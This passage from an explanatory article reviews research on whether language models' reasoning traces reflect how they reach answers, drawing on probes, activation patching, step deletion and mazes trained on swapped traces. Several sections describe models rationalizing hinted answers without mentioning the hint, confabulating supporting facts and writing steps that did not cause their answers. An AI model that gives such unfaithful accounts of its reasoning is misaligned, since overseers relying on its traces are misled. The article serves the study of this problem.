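and predicts the digit with the highest one. Training adjusts W and c until the predictions match the true values of B as often as possible. Kudo and colleagues then tested the probe on 2,000 other problems. They trained a separate probe for each token, layer and variable, which shows at what point in the text each value becomes readable.

The logit lens needs no training. At the end of each pass, a model converts its last layer's activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer to show which tokens the model would favor if it stopped there. It can miss information that the earlier layer stores in a different form, and it reads only one token at a time. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tracked the first token of the correct answer.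 If a model splits numbers into digits, the first token of 18 is "1", which is also the first token of 12 and 150.

### Is the probe reading the right thing?

A probe's accuracy means little without a suitable baseline. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained probes to predict which candidate a model was about to name in a logic puzzle, at points where it was about to name a wrong one. They used a baseline of 25% rather than the 20% expected from random guessing among five candidates, because a probe that had only learned to rule out the correct candidate would predict the model's choice 25% of the time.

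They also trained one probe on shuffled labels, which shows how well a probe can do by fitting noise, and another on random positions in the text. In the main experiment, these control probes scored 14% and 20%, while the real probe scored 97%.

Beating chance can still be too weak a test, because a probe may pick up clues that are plain from the text. *Before the Choice* (2026) compares a probe with a baseline that uses only seven features of the text and the model's choice, without any activations. The baseline scored 19.5% and the probe 2.0%.

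Testing on new types of problem guards against a probe that has learned to recognize the source of a question. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-14B's activations to classify problems as deductive, inductive or abductive. It was 100% accurate, but each type of problem came from a different dataset. When they removed everything in the activations that they could predict from the dataset, the number of options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance.

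That drop was almost guaranteed, because each type of reasoning had its own dataset. The experiment shows that the perfect score was uninformative, but it doesn't show that the model handles all three types alike. A better test would use several types of reasoning in one format.

Broken traces with correct answers are especially hard for probes to detect. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) tested probes that read a model's activations after it had been shown a complete solution. It reports that a probe trained on cases where the reasoning and the answer were both valid or both invalid detected fewer than half of the flawed solutions with valid answers. A probe trained on the mismatched cases as well did little better than chance on these solutions. The probe behind Phan and colleagues' critique vector did much better, but it read the model's own response after a planted arithmetic error.

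*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* finds that models represent validity and plausibility in similar directions, so a probe for valid arguments may partly detect plausible ones.

A probe that finds nothing needs a control too. Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the final answer to the activations, and their probe detected it at a tenth of its full strength. But the probe could still miss a signal that the model stores in another form.

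### Answers that are readable before the trace

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for pre-committed answers, which a model settles on before it writes any reasoning. They tested five open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible. They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, the colon in "Let's think step by step:", and calculated

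direction = average activations before "yes" answers − average activations before "no" answers.

They then scored new questions by how closely the activations pointed in this direction. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B.

| Task | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | AUC before the trace |
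|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behavior | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Plausible sports sentences | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

In Gemma 2 9B, the early answer was hardest to read on the task where the trace helped most. This fits Cox and colleagues' suggestion that the models work out their logical deductions while writing the trace. The suggestion doesn't fit the 2-billion-parameter version, whose AUC on logical deduction was only 0.688 even though the trace didn't improve its accuracy (62.4% without, 62.2% with). The smaller model's answers may have been unstable guesses.

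The probe predicts whatever the model will answer, so an AUC near 1 doesn't mean that the early answer is correct or that the model computed it. A model that relies on how familiar a sentence sounds could reach "yes" just as early as one that checked the facts.

Cox and colleagues tested whether the direction affects the answer by adding it to or subtracting it from the activations at every token the model wrote. This often turned correct answers into wrong ones. Random directions of the same size also changed some answers, up to about half at high strength, as expected if the model was guessing between two options. The probe's direction always changed more answers than the random ones did. In a separate test on a reasoning model, the probe predicted the answer with some success, but steering rarely changed it.

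The traces changed along with the answers. In one case, the steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported its new answer. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation. In other cases, which they call non-entailment, the model stated true facts and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them. Here the researchers deliberately produced a broken trace, but the answer was wrong.

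A correct early answer could survive a faulty trace in the same way. Cox and colleagues point out that a model with high initial confidence may do better to return to its first answer than to follow a mistake to its conclusion, but they didn't test this. Their steering also acted on the tokens of the final answer, so in the non-entailment cases it may have pushed the model toward "yes" or "no" at the last moment without changing any earlier commitment.

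### Detecting rationalization

An early answer may also come from a hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert had chosen A. They labeled a model's reasoning "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option, "aligned" if it would have chosen that option anyway, and "resistant" if it kept a different answer. They left out traces that mentioned the hint.

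Before the trace began, a probe distinguished motivated cases from the other two kinds with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82. At separating motivated cases from aligned ones, it did about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model that read the whole trace. A probe at the end of the trace did better than GPT-5 nano for all three models, though only slightly for Llama. A stronger model reading the trace might have matched this later probe.

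It isn't clear what these probes detect. The hint conflicts with the answer the model would have given without it in motivated cases, but not in aligned cases. The probes may be detecting that conflict, or the model's uncertainty about the question, rather than a decision to rationalize. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the features their probes use cause the behavior.

They also trained probes to read which option the hint had suggested. For Qwen3-8B on one set of questions, probes on a middle layer were 99% accurate at the start of the trace, close to chance (25%) in the middle, and 95% accurate at the end. The model could still attend to the hint in the prompt whenever it generated a token, so a value that a probe can't read may still be available to the model.

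### Early answers in mathematics

Liu and colleagues looked for early answers to mathematics problems in 11 languages. They cut traces from three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models at different points and made the models give a number immediately. With no trace, the 32-billion-parameter model answered roughly 20% of grade-school problems correctly in many of the widely used languages.

Their latent reasoning score summarizes the results over all cut-off points:

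score = ∫₀¹ a(r)(1 − g(r)) dr.

Here a(r) is the model's accuracy when it sees a fraction r of the trace, and g(r) is the share of the problems it gets right where that part of the trace already contains the correct answer. The score is high if the model often answers correctly before it has written the answer.

| Problems | 7B model | 14B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade school, English | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
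| Grade school, Swahili | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| AIME, English | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Early answers almost disappeared on AIME problems, where broken traces are a greater concern. Silent computation that is enough for grade-school arithmetic may therefore explain few correct answers to competition problems.

The score doesn't measure how much of a problem the model solved silently. If the trace for Janet's problem stops after "9 eggs left", the model only has to multiply by 2, but a correct answer counts as latent reasoning because 18 hasn't appeared in the trace yet. A low score is also ambiguous. Nemotron-32B, a model trained by reinforcement learning, scored only 0.11 on the English grade-school problems because it often wrote the correct answer early and then kept reasoning.

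To check for memorization, Liu and colleagues took the grade-school problems that each model had solved without a trace in at least one of ten attempts. They changed one number in each problem and counted how often the model still gave the old answer. In English, the models did this on 27% to 32% of the problems without a trace, depending on the model, and on 16% to 25% when they could write a new trace. The old answer was still correct for about 10% of the edited problems, so these figures overstate recall somewhat.

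Liu and colleagues conclude that the models mostly recompute their answers. But they didn't report how often the models gave the correct new answer, and a model that neither remembered nor computed anything would also fail to give the old answer. Lan and colleagues' experiment did score the new answers, so it is better evidence that some computation happens without a reasoning trace.

The models also solved 70% to 86% of the English problems after rewording, again without a reasoning trace. They could still have been recalling answers, since recall can survive rewording. The drop from 100% could mean that the models had memorized the original wording, but it could also be chance, because a model that solved a problem once in ten tries could easily miss it in the next ten.

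These results, like those from the logit lens, concern only the final answer. The lens showed the correct answer rising through the layers similarly in every language, but Liu and colleagues didn't look for the steps that led to it.

### Intermediate values

Kudo and colleagues did track the steps. In the problem with A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3, the best probes on Qwen2.5-7B recovered the value of B in 50.5% of cases before the trace began, and the value of A in 17.9%. While the model wrote the trace, these figures rose to 100% for B and at least 97% for A. B became recoverable before A, as expected if the model uses B to calculate A. The order was the same in eight other models.

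The training and test problems shared no arithmetic expressions, so memorizing that "2 + 3" means 5 would not have helped a probe. The models also seemed to skip unnecessary computation. When Kudo and colleagues added a third variable that the question didn't require, the probes recovered its value in at most 44% of cases.

Cox and colleagues tested a version of the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and could predict its answers to questions about anachronisms almost perfectly before it wrote the trace. The two results are compatible because a model can settle a yes-or-no question about facts in one pass but may need written steps for a chain of sums.

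The traces in Kudo and colleagues' problems are correct, though, and the values became readable only a few tokens before the model wrote them, so the probes may have been detecting the number the model was about to write. Han and colleagues tested for this by training separate probes for the next candidate a model would name and for its final answer, and applying both at the same points in the trace.

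| Just before a wrong candidate | Next candidate | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (baseline 23.4%) | 22.1% (baseline 18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (baseline 24.4%) | 24.0% (baseline 19.2%) |

The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. In Qwen, the probe's accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before. This isn't a general rule, because Han and colleagues found the final answer easier to read than the next candidate when they used a different kind of probe on Qwen3-8B with factual questions.

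A correct probe prediction is therefore more informative when the model writes a different value. Kudo and colleagues give an example from Llama 3.2 3B in which B was 4 but the model wrote a wrong value, even though the probe had predicted 4 earlier in the trace. They often saw this when the model made a mistake. The correct value was readable in those runs, but their final answers were wrong.

### Steps in models that reason without words

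Latent reasoning models do their intermediate reasoning without writing text. They feed their last-layer activations back in as the next input, called a latent token, instead of turning them into a word. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied two such designs, Coconut and CODI, each built on two small language models.

In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords that take 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus that take 5 minutes each. The steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe converted one model's latent tokens into words, 30 was the top result at one position, 40 at a later one and 70 after that.

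A program automated this search over a set of grade-school problems. It took the ten most likely words at each position and worked backwards from the answer, checking that the numbers used in each step appeared before that step's result. It counted numbers in the question as already available.

| Solution the program looked for | Share of problems in which it was found |
|---|---|
| An expected solution, when the model's answer was correct | 65% to 93% |
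| An expected solution, when the model's answer was wrong | 24% to 36% |
| Any of five solutions to other problems | 2% to 8% |

The last row shows that the program didn't find solutions everywhere. The rate in the first row depends on counting the question's numbers as available. Without them, it fell to between 8% and 17% in three of the four models, which mostly stored results like 30 and 40 but not the numbers that produced them. Counting the question's numbers is reasonable because a model can look back at the question.

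Another of their experiments gives better evidence against recall. They changed a number in the question and checked whether the decoded value changed to match. In the model with the clearest results, they found a chain of steps leading to the answer in 93% of correct cases when each step had to pass at least one of three such checks, and in 67% when each step had to pass all three. A stored answer to the original problem wouldn't produce this pattern.

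Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe their evidence as correlational, since finding a solution in the latent tokens doesn't prove that the model used it. They had also trained the models on worked solutions, so it isn't surprising that similar steps appeared inside. An ordinary model that writes one calculation and performs another internally hasn't been trained this way, and its hidden steps may be much harder to decode.

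### Why readable information may go unused

A layer's activations can contain thousands of numbers, and later layers may respond to only some of the patterns in them. A probe can use any pattern that helps it predict the label, including one later layers ignore. It may also do part of the computation itself, by combining two pieces of information that the model never combines.

The latent reasoning models show this gap. For about a quarter to a third of their wrong answers, the program still found an expected solution, but an incorrect one was more prominent. On two sets of logic problems, the models almost always gave the same answers without any latent tokens, so those answers didn't depend on what the tokens contained.

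A similar problem affects models that process images. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) found that probes identified the items in a correct solution more accurately than they predicted whether the model would answer correctly. The models represented the relevant items but didn't reliably combine them into a correct answer.

Steering can help show whether a model uses the information a probe reads. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) covers Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters at eight stages of training. Probes could read the target information almost perfectly from the earliest stage, but pushing the activations in the probe's direction had no meaningful effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and stage. A failed push doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the information, because it may rely on another copy or a different pattern.

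Models sometimes seem to use the information. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B could still judge syllogisms with only a small part of the activations kept at a given layer. The effect carried over to syllogisms with made-up words. A syllogism's validity could also be read almost perfectly from the middle or later layers of both models.

Even a failed trace can contain useful information. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes experiments that copy activations from a trace into another run of the model. The second run can give the correct answer even if the original trace ended in a wrong one.

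### A two-step problem

Suppose a baker makes 6 trays of 4 rolls and sells 5 rolls. There were 24 rolls, so 19 are left. A model writes that 6 × 4 = 26 and 26 − 5 = 21, but answers 19. Researchers could train probes for the number of rolls baked and the number left, using many similar problems but none that multiply 6 by 4. They would then compare the probes' readings on this problem with their readings on a version with 7 trays, where the correct values are 28 and 23.

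| What the probes read | Guess | Recall | Hidden computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trace | No clear value, or an early favorite | 19, with no need for 24 | 24 and perhaps 19, or neither if the model computes them later |
| After the model writes 26 | No reason to expect 24 | 19 may remain readable | 24 is readable despite the written 26 |
| Order of the values | No consistent order | 19 doesn't depend on an earlier 24 | 24 appears at an earlier token or layer than 19 |
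| With 7 trays | No reliable link to 28 or 23 | Still 19 | 28, then 23 |

Detecting 19 inside the model just before it writes "19" would not help us choose between the explanations, since they all predict it. Detecting 19 before the trace starts would rule out a last-minute guess but would fit the other explanations. The best evidence for computation would be an internal 24 that appears while the model writes 26, comes before the 19, and changes to 28 when there are 7 trays.

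An informed guess could produce some of the same readings. The model might work out 24, fail to subtract 5, and pick a number a little below 24. If so, the probe for the number left should waver between values such as 18, 19 and 20, and the model's answers should vary between attempts.

The model could also contain the 24 without using it. Most models' training data includes 6 × 4 = 24 many times, so the 24 might become active as soon as the model reads the question, even if the 19 comes from memory. Researchers could test this by replacing the pattern for 24 with the pattern for 30, which should change the answer to 25 if the model uses that value. An unchanged 19 would be less conclusive, because the model might have used a copy of the 24 that the researchers missed.

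## Did the written steps cause the answer?

In the baker's problem, the model writes 6 × 4 = 26 and 26 − 5 = 21 but answers 19, which is correct. The wrong product can't have led to that answer. The model may still have used other parts of the trace, or benefited just from writing it. To find out, researchers change the trace, or the activations behind it, and check whether the answer changes.

### Routes through the trace and around it

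There are at least four ways to get from the question to the answer, and a model can use several at once.

| Route | Path | In the baker's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Written content | Question → what the trace states → answer | The model rereads "6 × 4" and "− 5" in its trace and works them out again |
| Extra computation | Question → passes spent writing the trace → answer | The model works out 24 and 19 in its activations while it writes other numbers |
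| Around the trace | Question → answer | The model remembers 19, guesses it, or computes it in one pass |
| Early answer | Question → early answer → both the trace and the final answer | The model settles on 19 first and then writes steps to go with it |

A broken trace can help through either of the first two routes. It may contain useful values next to the error, as Janet's does, and the extra passes can be useful regardless of the text. Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a New York University experiment in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable trace. According to Barez and colleagues, the dots helped most after training with dense supervision, so they may help an ordinary model less.

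In the same essay, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, compares traces to words people mumble to jog their memory, when the choice of words barely matters. If he is right, a broken trace could help a model recall an answer that it would miss without any trace.

### Deleting and replacing steps

In the simplest tests, researchers delete a step of the trace, cut the trace short, reword it or replace it with filler, and then have the model answer. Cutting the trace short shows how much of it the model needs. Rewording keeps the meaning, so if the answer changes, the exact words probably mattered. Replacing the trace with a long row of dots removes the content but keeps the extra forward passes. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) instead uses a single "...", which removes nearly all of the content and the extra passes.

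In a 2025 study of open reasoning models, cited by Quanta Magazine, 30% to 60% of the written steps had "minimal causal impact" on answers to math questions.

But an unchanged answer is hard to interpret. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model still answers 12 when the step "144 = 12 × 12" is deleted from its trace for √144. The model may have memorized the answer, or it may have a second way to compute it. They also describe a "Hydra effect", in which one internal route takes over when another is blocked. The deleted step could therefore have caused the answer in the original run, even though the model can also reach it without that step.

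A changed answer is ambiguous too, because deleting a step can leave text that the model would never have written. The model may then fail because the text is strange rather than because it needed the step.

### A deletion score that points the wrong way

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared such tests with human judgments from FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of traces from four models on questions about logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology. Annotators had labeled each trace faithful or unfaithful.

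| | Labeled faithful | Labeled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 682 | 107 |
| Wrong answer | 281 | 233 |

About 14% of the correct answers came with an unfaithful trace, compared with 45% of the wrong ones.

The benchmark's deletion score removes each of the T steps in turn and averages the change in the probability of the model's answer:

score = (1/T) Σ |P(answer | full trace) − P(answer | trace without step i)|.

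Among correct answers, faithful traces had a lower average score (0.230) than unfaithful ones (0.405), although a high score is supposed to show that the answer depends on the steps and that the trace is therefore faithful. Used as intended, the score would rank a faithful trace above an unfaithful one only 33% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can solve a problem will rebuild the answer when a step is missing, but a model that wrote its steps to fit an answer it couldn't otherwise reach can't do this. The competent model then looks unfaithful because it still reaches the answer without the missing step.

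The same reversal appeared in a second set of traces, where models had switched from a wrong answer to a correct one after a hint. But the comparison traces came from problems the models had solved without a hint, so we would expect those answers to survive deletions. The result supports the explanation, though it isn't an independent test of whether the score measures faithfulness.

The table gives the AUC of three signals for separating faithful from unfaithful traces (0.5 is chance). The first row reverses the deletion score, so a low score counts as faithful. It covers only the two open models.

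| Signal | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion score, reversed | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Whether each step follows from the text before it | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o-mini reads the whole trace | 0.83 | 0.68 |

The first two signals worked moderately well on correct answers, but neither was detectably better than chance on wrong ones. The second mostly measured length, since counting the steps gave the same pattern. GPT-4o-mini did best in both columns.

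The labels are also limited because annotators can't observe what caused an answer, only whether the trace looks as if it did. Angdembay and colleagues also think the annotators could probably see whether each answer was correct. GPT-4o-mini may agree with the annotators partly because it also judges the text.

A different definition of unfaithfulness gives different results. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure how much each step depends on earlier text that doesn't logically support it. Traces that scored as unfaithful tended to have more uncertain predictions, but were weakly or inconsistently linked to wrong answers.

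### Patching a stated step

Activation patching tests a step without changing the text. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) designed each patch so that it should produce a particular new answer. Their problems are chains of two to six lookups among made-up names, which a model can't have memorized.

Suppose the prompt says that Blick's guide is Grunkum, that Grunkum's cook is Tarvo and that Plimmet's cook is Sorvek, and it asks for the cook of Blick's guide. The test has four steps:

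1. Run the model on the original prompt. It writes "Grunkum" as its first step and answers "Tarvo".
2. Change the first fact so that Blick's guide is Plimmet. Run the model again and save its activations at one layer, at the tokens where it writes "Plimmet".
3. Go back to the original run and insert the saved activations at the tokens for "Grunkum". The text still reads "Grunkum".
4. Let the model continue. If it now answers "Sorvek", the activations at the stated step carried the name that determined the answer.

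If the model gave some other wrong answer, the patch might only have disrupted its processing. For comparison, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane ran an ordinary text test on the same steps, replacing the written name and deleting everything after it.

| Model | Patch gives the target answer | Text edit gives the target answer | Gap on matched steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 76.9% | 88.2% | 11.4 points |
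| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.8% | 67.6% | 9.9 points |

The last column covers only steps that went through both tests, so its values can differ from the result of a simple subtraction. For Qwen3-4B, 111 steps changed the answer to the target only in the text test, and 14 did so only in the patching test.

The controls support the method. In Qwen3-4B, the same patch at a random position gave the target answer 11.3% of the time, and a patch after the answer had no effect. Patching the fact in the prompt succeeded 83% of the time, which is roughly the most one could expect from patching a step. Patching the stated steps succeeded about 93% as often (the paper says 96%).

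Qwen3-4B's rate stayed between 75% and 79% at every chain length, while Qwen3-1.7B's fell from 68.4% with two lookups to 29.7% with six. The gap between the tests was largest on Qwen3-4B's easiest problems, at 20.2 points.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text tests overstate how much models rely on their steps. An edited name is visible, so a model may follow it even if it wouldn't have used the original. But patching can understate reliance. It changes one layer and those above it, so later tokens can still access the original name through the layers below. The patches also cut off part of a name when the two names differ in length. The true rate of reliance could therefore lie between the text and patching results.

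All the original runs had correct answers in the required format, and the task requires the model to work through a chain of lookups. The result is good evidence that written steps can cause an answer, but it doesn't show how often they do when the trace contains an error. In the baker's problem, researchers could replace the activations at the written 26 with those from a run in which the model wrote 36. If the model still answered 19, it probably wasn't using the written number.

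### Shared features and fragile explanations

Another approach compares a run with a trace to one without. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many separate features, which they call concepts. They found the features that were active at the answer in both runs, removed them, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

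They tested five models on four sets of questions. The two runs generally shared many features, but the amount of overlap barely predicted the size of the causal effect. A case with above-average overlap had a 54% chance of an above-average effect, where 50% would mean no relationship. These features are patterns inside the model, not words in the trace, and in a case study some of the important ones never appeared in the text.

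Removing the shared features lowered the answer's probability much more than removing random ones. That isn't surprising, because Wang and colleagues used only cases where both runs gave the same answer and looked at the position where the model was about to state it. The shared features may just represent that answer. In the main test, the researchers also removed the features from the run without a trace, which had no written steps that could have caused the answer.

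In *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) deliberately had models answer first and explain afterwards, so the written steps could not have caused the answer. Their method, MATCHA, also adds stray tokens to the question, chosen to disrupt the explanation but keep the answer. In one example, three children have 9, 5 and 2 balloons, and the model has to find the total. Given a garbled version of this question, DeepSeek-R1-7B correctly answered 16, but in its explanation it counted the last 2 twice, got 18, and noted the mismatch.

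Across three sets of questions, added tokens produced a correct answer with wrong reasoning in 3.7% to 13.7% of the cases a model had originally answered correctly. More often, they changed the answer. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B kept both the correct answer and sound reasoning in 39.0% of these cases, kept only the correct answer in 14.7%, and answered incorrectly in 46.3%. Random tokens produced a correct answer with wrong reasoning in 10.0% of cases, so choosing the tokens carefully raised the rate by only a few percentage points.

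MATCHA shows that a model can explain a correct answer badly. But the model gives its explanation after the answer, so the results provide little evidence about traces written before an answer.

### Training on the wrong traces

Researchers can also control what a model learns about traces. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues at Arizona State University trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The traces were records of A*, a standard search algorithm, so a program could check every step.

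Some models learned from correct traces and others from swapped traces, which paired each maze and its correct path with the search record of a different maze. The table shows how often the models found a valid path in test mazes.

| Training mazes | Traces | Mazes of the same type | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% |
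| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces never produced a valid trace, yet they did at least as well in these tests as models trained on correct traces. Their training had removed any link between the trace and the maze, so they must have worked out the path in their activations. A guess is very unlikely to produce a whole correct path, and a memorized answer doesn't help with a new maze. This is strong evidence of hidden competence, though only at one narrow task.

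It is less clear what the swapped traces contributed. They may have given the models extra passes when solving a maze, or practice with search records may have improved learning. Removing the trace from a trained model would help separate these explanations.

The models trained on correct traces also produced invalid ones. Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on 50,000 mazes and tested it on progressively harder mazes. Among its correct paths, the share with an invalid trace was 12% on mazes like those in training and 48% on the hardest. No language model graded the traces, so unreliable judges can't explain the rise. But a single invalid step failed a trace, and longer traces offer more chances to fail.

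Reinforcement learning widened the gap between correct answers and valid traces. For the model trained on random walls with correct traces, accuracy on loop-free mazes rose from 40.8% to 63.7%, while the share of its correct paths with valid traces fell from 89.0% to 52.1%.

In another experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues varied the share of swapped traces. Accuracy fell at small shares but recovered as the share approached 100%. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. This makes sense if a model learns either to use its trace or to ignore it, and does worse when the mix of traces doesn't consistently favor either.

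These results may not carry over to ordinary language models. The maze models had about 380 million parameters, a vocabulary of 944 tokens and a single task. They learned from the swapped traces that a trace has nothing to do with the problem, whereas a general model learns from text in which the reasoning usually bears on the answer. The experiment shows that this kind of network can learn to solve problems independently of what it writes, but not that commercial models do so. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results after fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, but they warn that its unknown earlier training makes the result harder to interpret.

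Other training experiments disagree, partly because they use different kinds of wrong trace:

- *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) fine-tuned small pretrained models to answer questions. Incorrect traces gave the highest final accuracy on one dataset and about the same accuracy as correct traces on two others.
- *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that model-written traces with wrong final answers can be better training material than correct human-written ones. But a trace with a wrong answer may still contain many good steps.
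- *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025) found the opposite for Llama 3.1 8B, which did best when it learned only from traces that led to correct answers.

Word problems also give a less striking result than mazes. Puduppully and colleagues trained models on traces in which the tokens of the opening sentences were in random order. With 10% of the sentences scrambled, accuracy ranged from 60.1% to 99.9% across six test conditions. With all of them scrambled, it was 66.6% in the best condition and below 5% in the other five. The researchers call the decline gradual, which is fair only for the best condition. In the other five, the models seem to have needed readable steps.

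### Can a trace explain an answer?

Barez and colleagues argue that a trace explains an answer only if it identifies the answer's important causes and correctly describes how they relate. They doubt that traces can do this reliably, because a model computes many things in parallel and a written argument can follow only one line of reasoning. They estimate that 217 of 1,000 recent papers about traces nevertheless built methods or safety arguments on the assumption that traces reflect the model's computation.

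*Position* (2025), a paper from the Arizona State group, urges researchers to stop treating the tokens in a reasoning trace as thoughts. The group makes a more limited claim in *Beyond Semantics*, which is that traces can have a readable meaning but don't need one to improve accuracy.

Zaman and Srivastava reply that a popular test exaggerates the problem. The test adds a hint to the question, such as a Stanford professor's opinion that the answer is A. If the model switches to A without mentioning the hint, its trace counts as unfaithful. When three small models switched to the hinted answer, at least 80% of their traces failed the test. But a trace can omit one cause and still describe others accurately, which would make it incomplete rather than false.

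To check, they replaced each failed trace with a single "...". The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one, so the traces in those cases had affected the answer even though they didn't mention the hint.

They also measured how the hint's influence was divided between two routes:

direct effect = P(A | question with hint, original trace) − P(A | original question, original trace),

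indirect effect = P(A | original question, trace written with hint) − P(A | original question, original trace).

Suppose a model gives A a 10% probability without the hint. Adding the hint but keeping the original trace raises this to 40%, so the direct effect is 30 points. Leaving the hint out but using the trace written with it raises the probability from 10% to 35%, so the indirect effect is 25 points. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. When the hint was in the prompt's metadata, the direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect.

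This is good evidence that traces influence answers, but it doesn't rule out rationalization. A model might settle on A because of the hint and then write an argument for A. A model given that argument without the hint would probably favor A too, even though the argument didn't cause the original answer.

Zaman and Srivastava's third argument is weaker. They sampled many traces and calculated the chance that at least one of k mentions the hint. For one model with the professor's hint, that chance was nearly 90% at k = 16. But as with pass@k, a low chance per trace can produce a high chance across many traces. If each trace independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it 89% of the time. They also acknowledge that the language model they used to detect these mentions had a precision of 36% and a detection rate of 31%.

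The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness and that hard problems may force a model to rely on its written steps. Both papers recommend testing a trace causally instead of assuming it is faithful.

Most of this evidence comes from small open models. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed agreed that negative results from such models may not apply to the newest commercial ones. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI argued that its models reason as people do, and pointed to the published reasoning behind a 2026 mathematical proof. But OpenAI released a rewritten summary, not the original trace, so outsiders can't use it to test whether the written steps caused the result.

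### If the trace had no effect

If researchers patch every number in the baker's trace, replace the text with unrelated text of the same length, and still get 19, they can be fairly confident that the answer didn't depend on the trace's content. The answer might still have depended on the extra forward passes, which they could test by removing the unrelated text.

If the answer stays the same after that too, the trace didn't cause it, but the answer could still be a guess, a memory or the result of hidden computation. Editing the trace can't distinguish these cases, because the answer doesn't depend on the trace in any of them.
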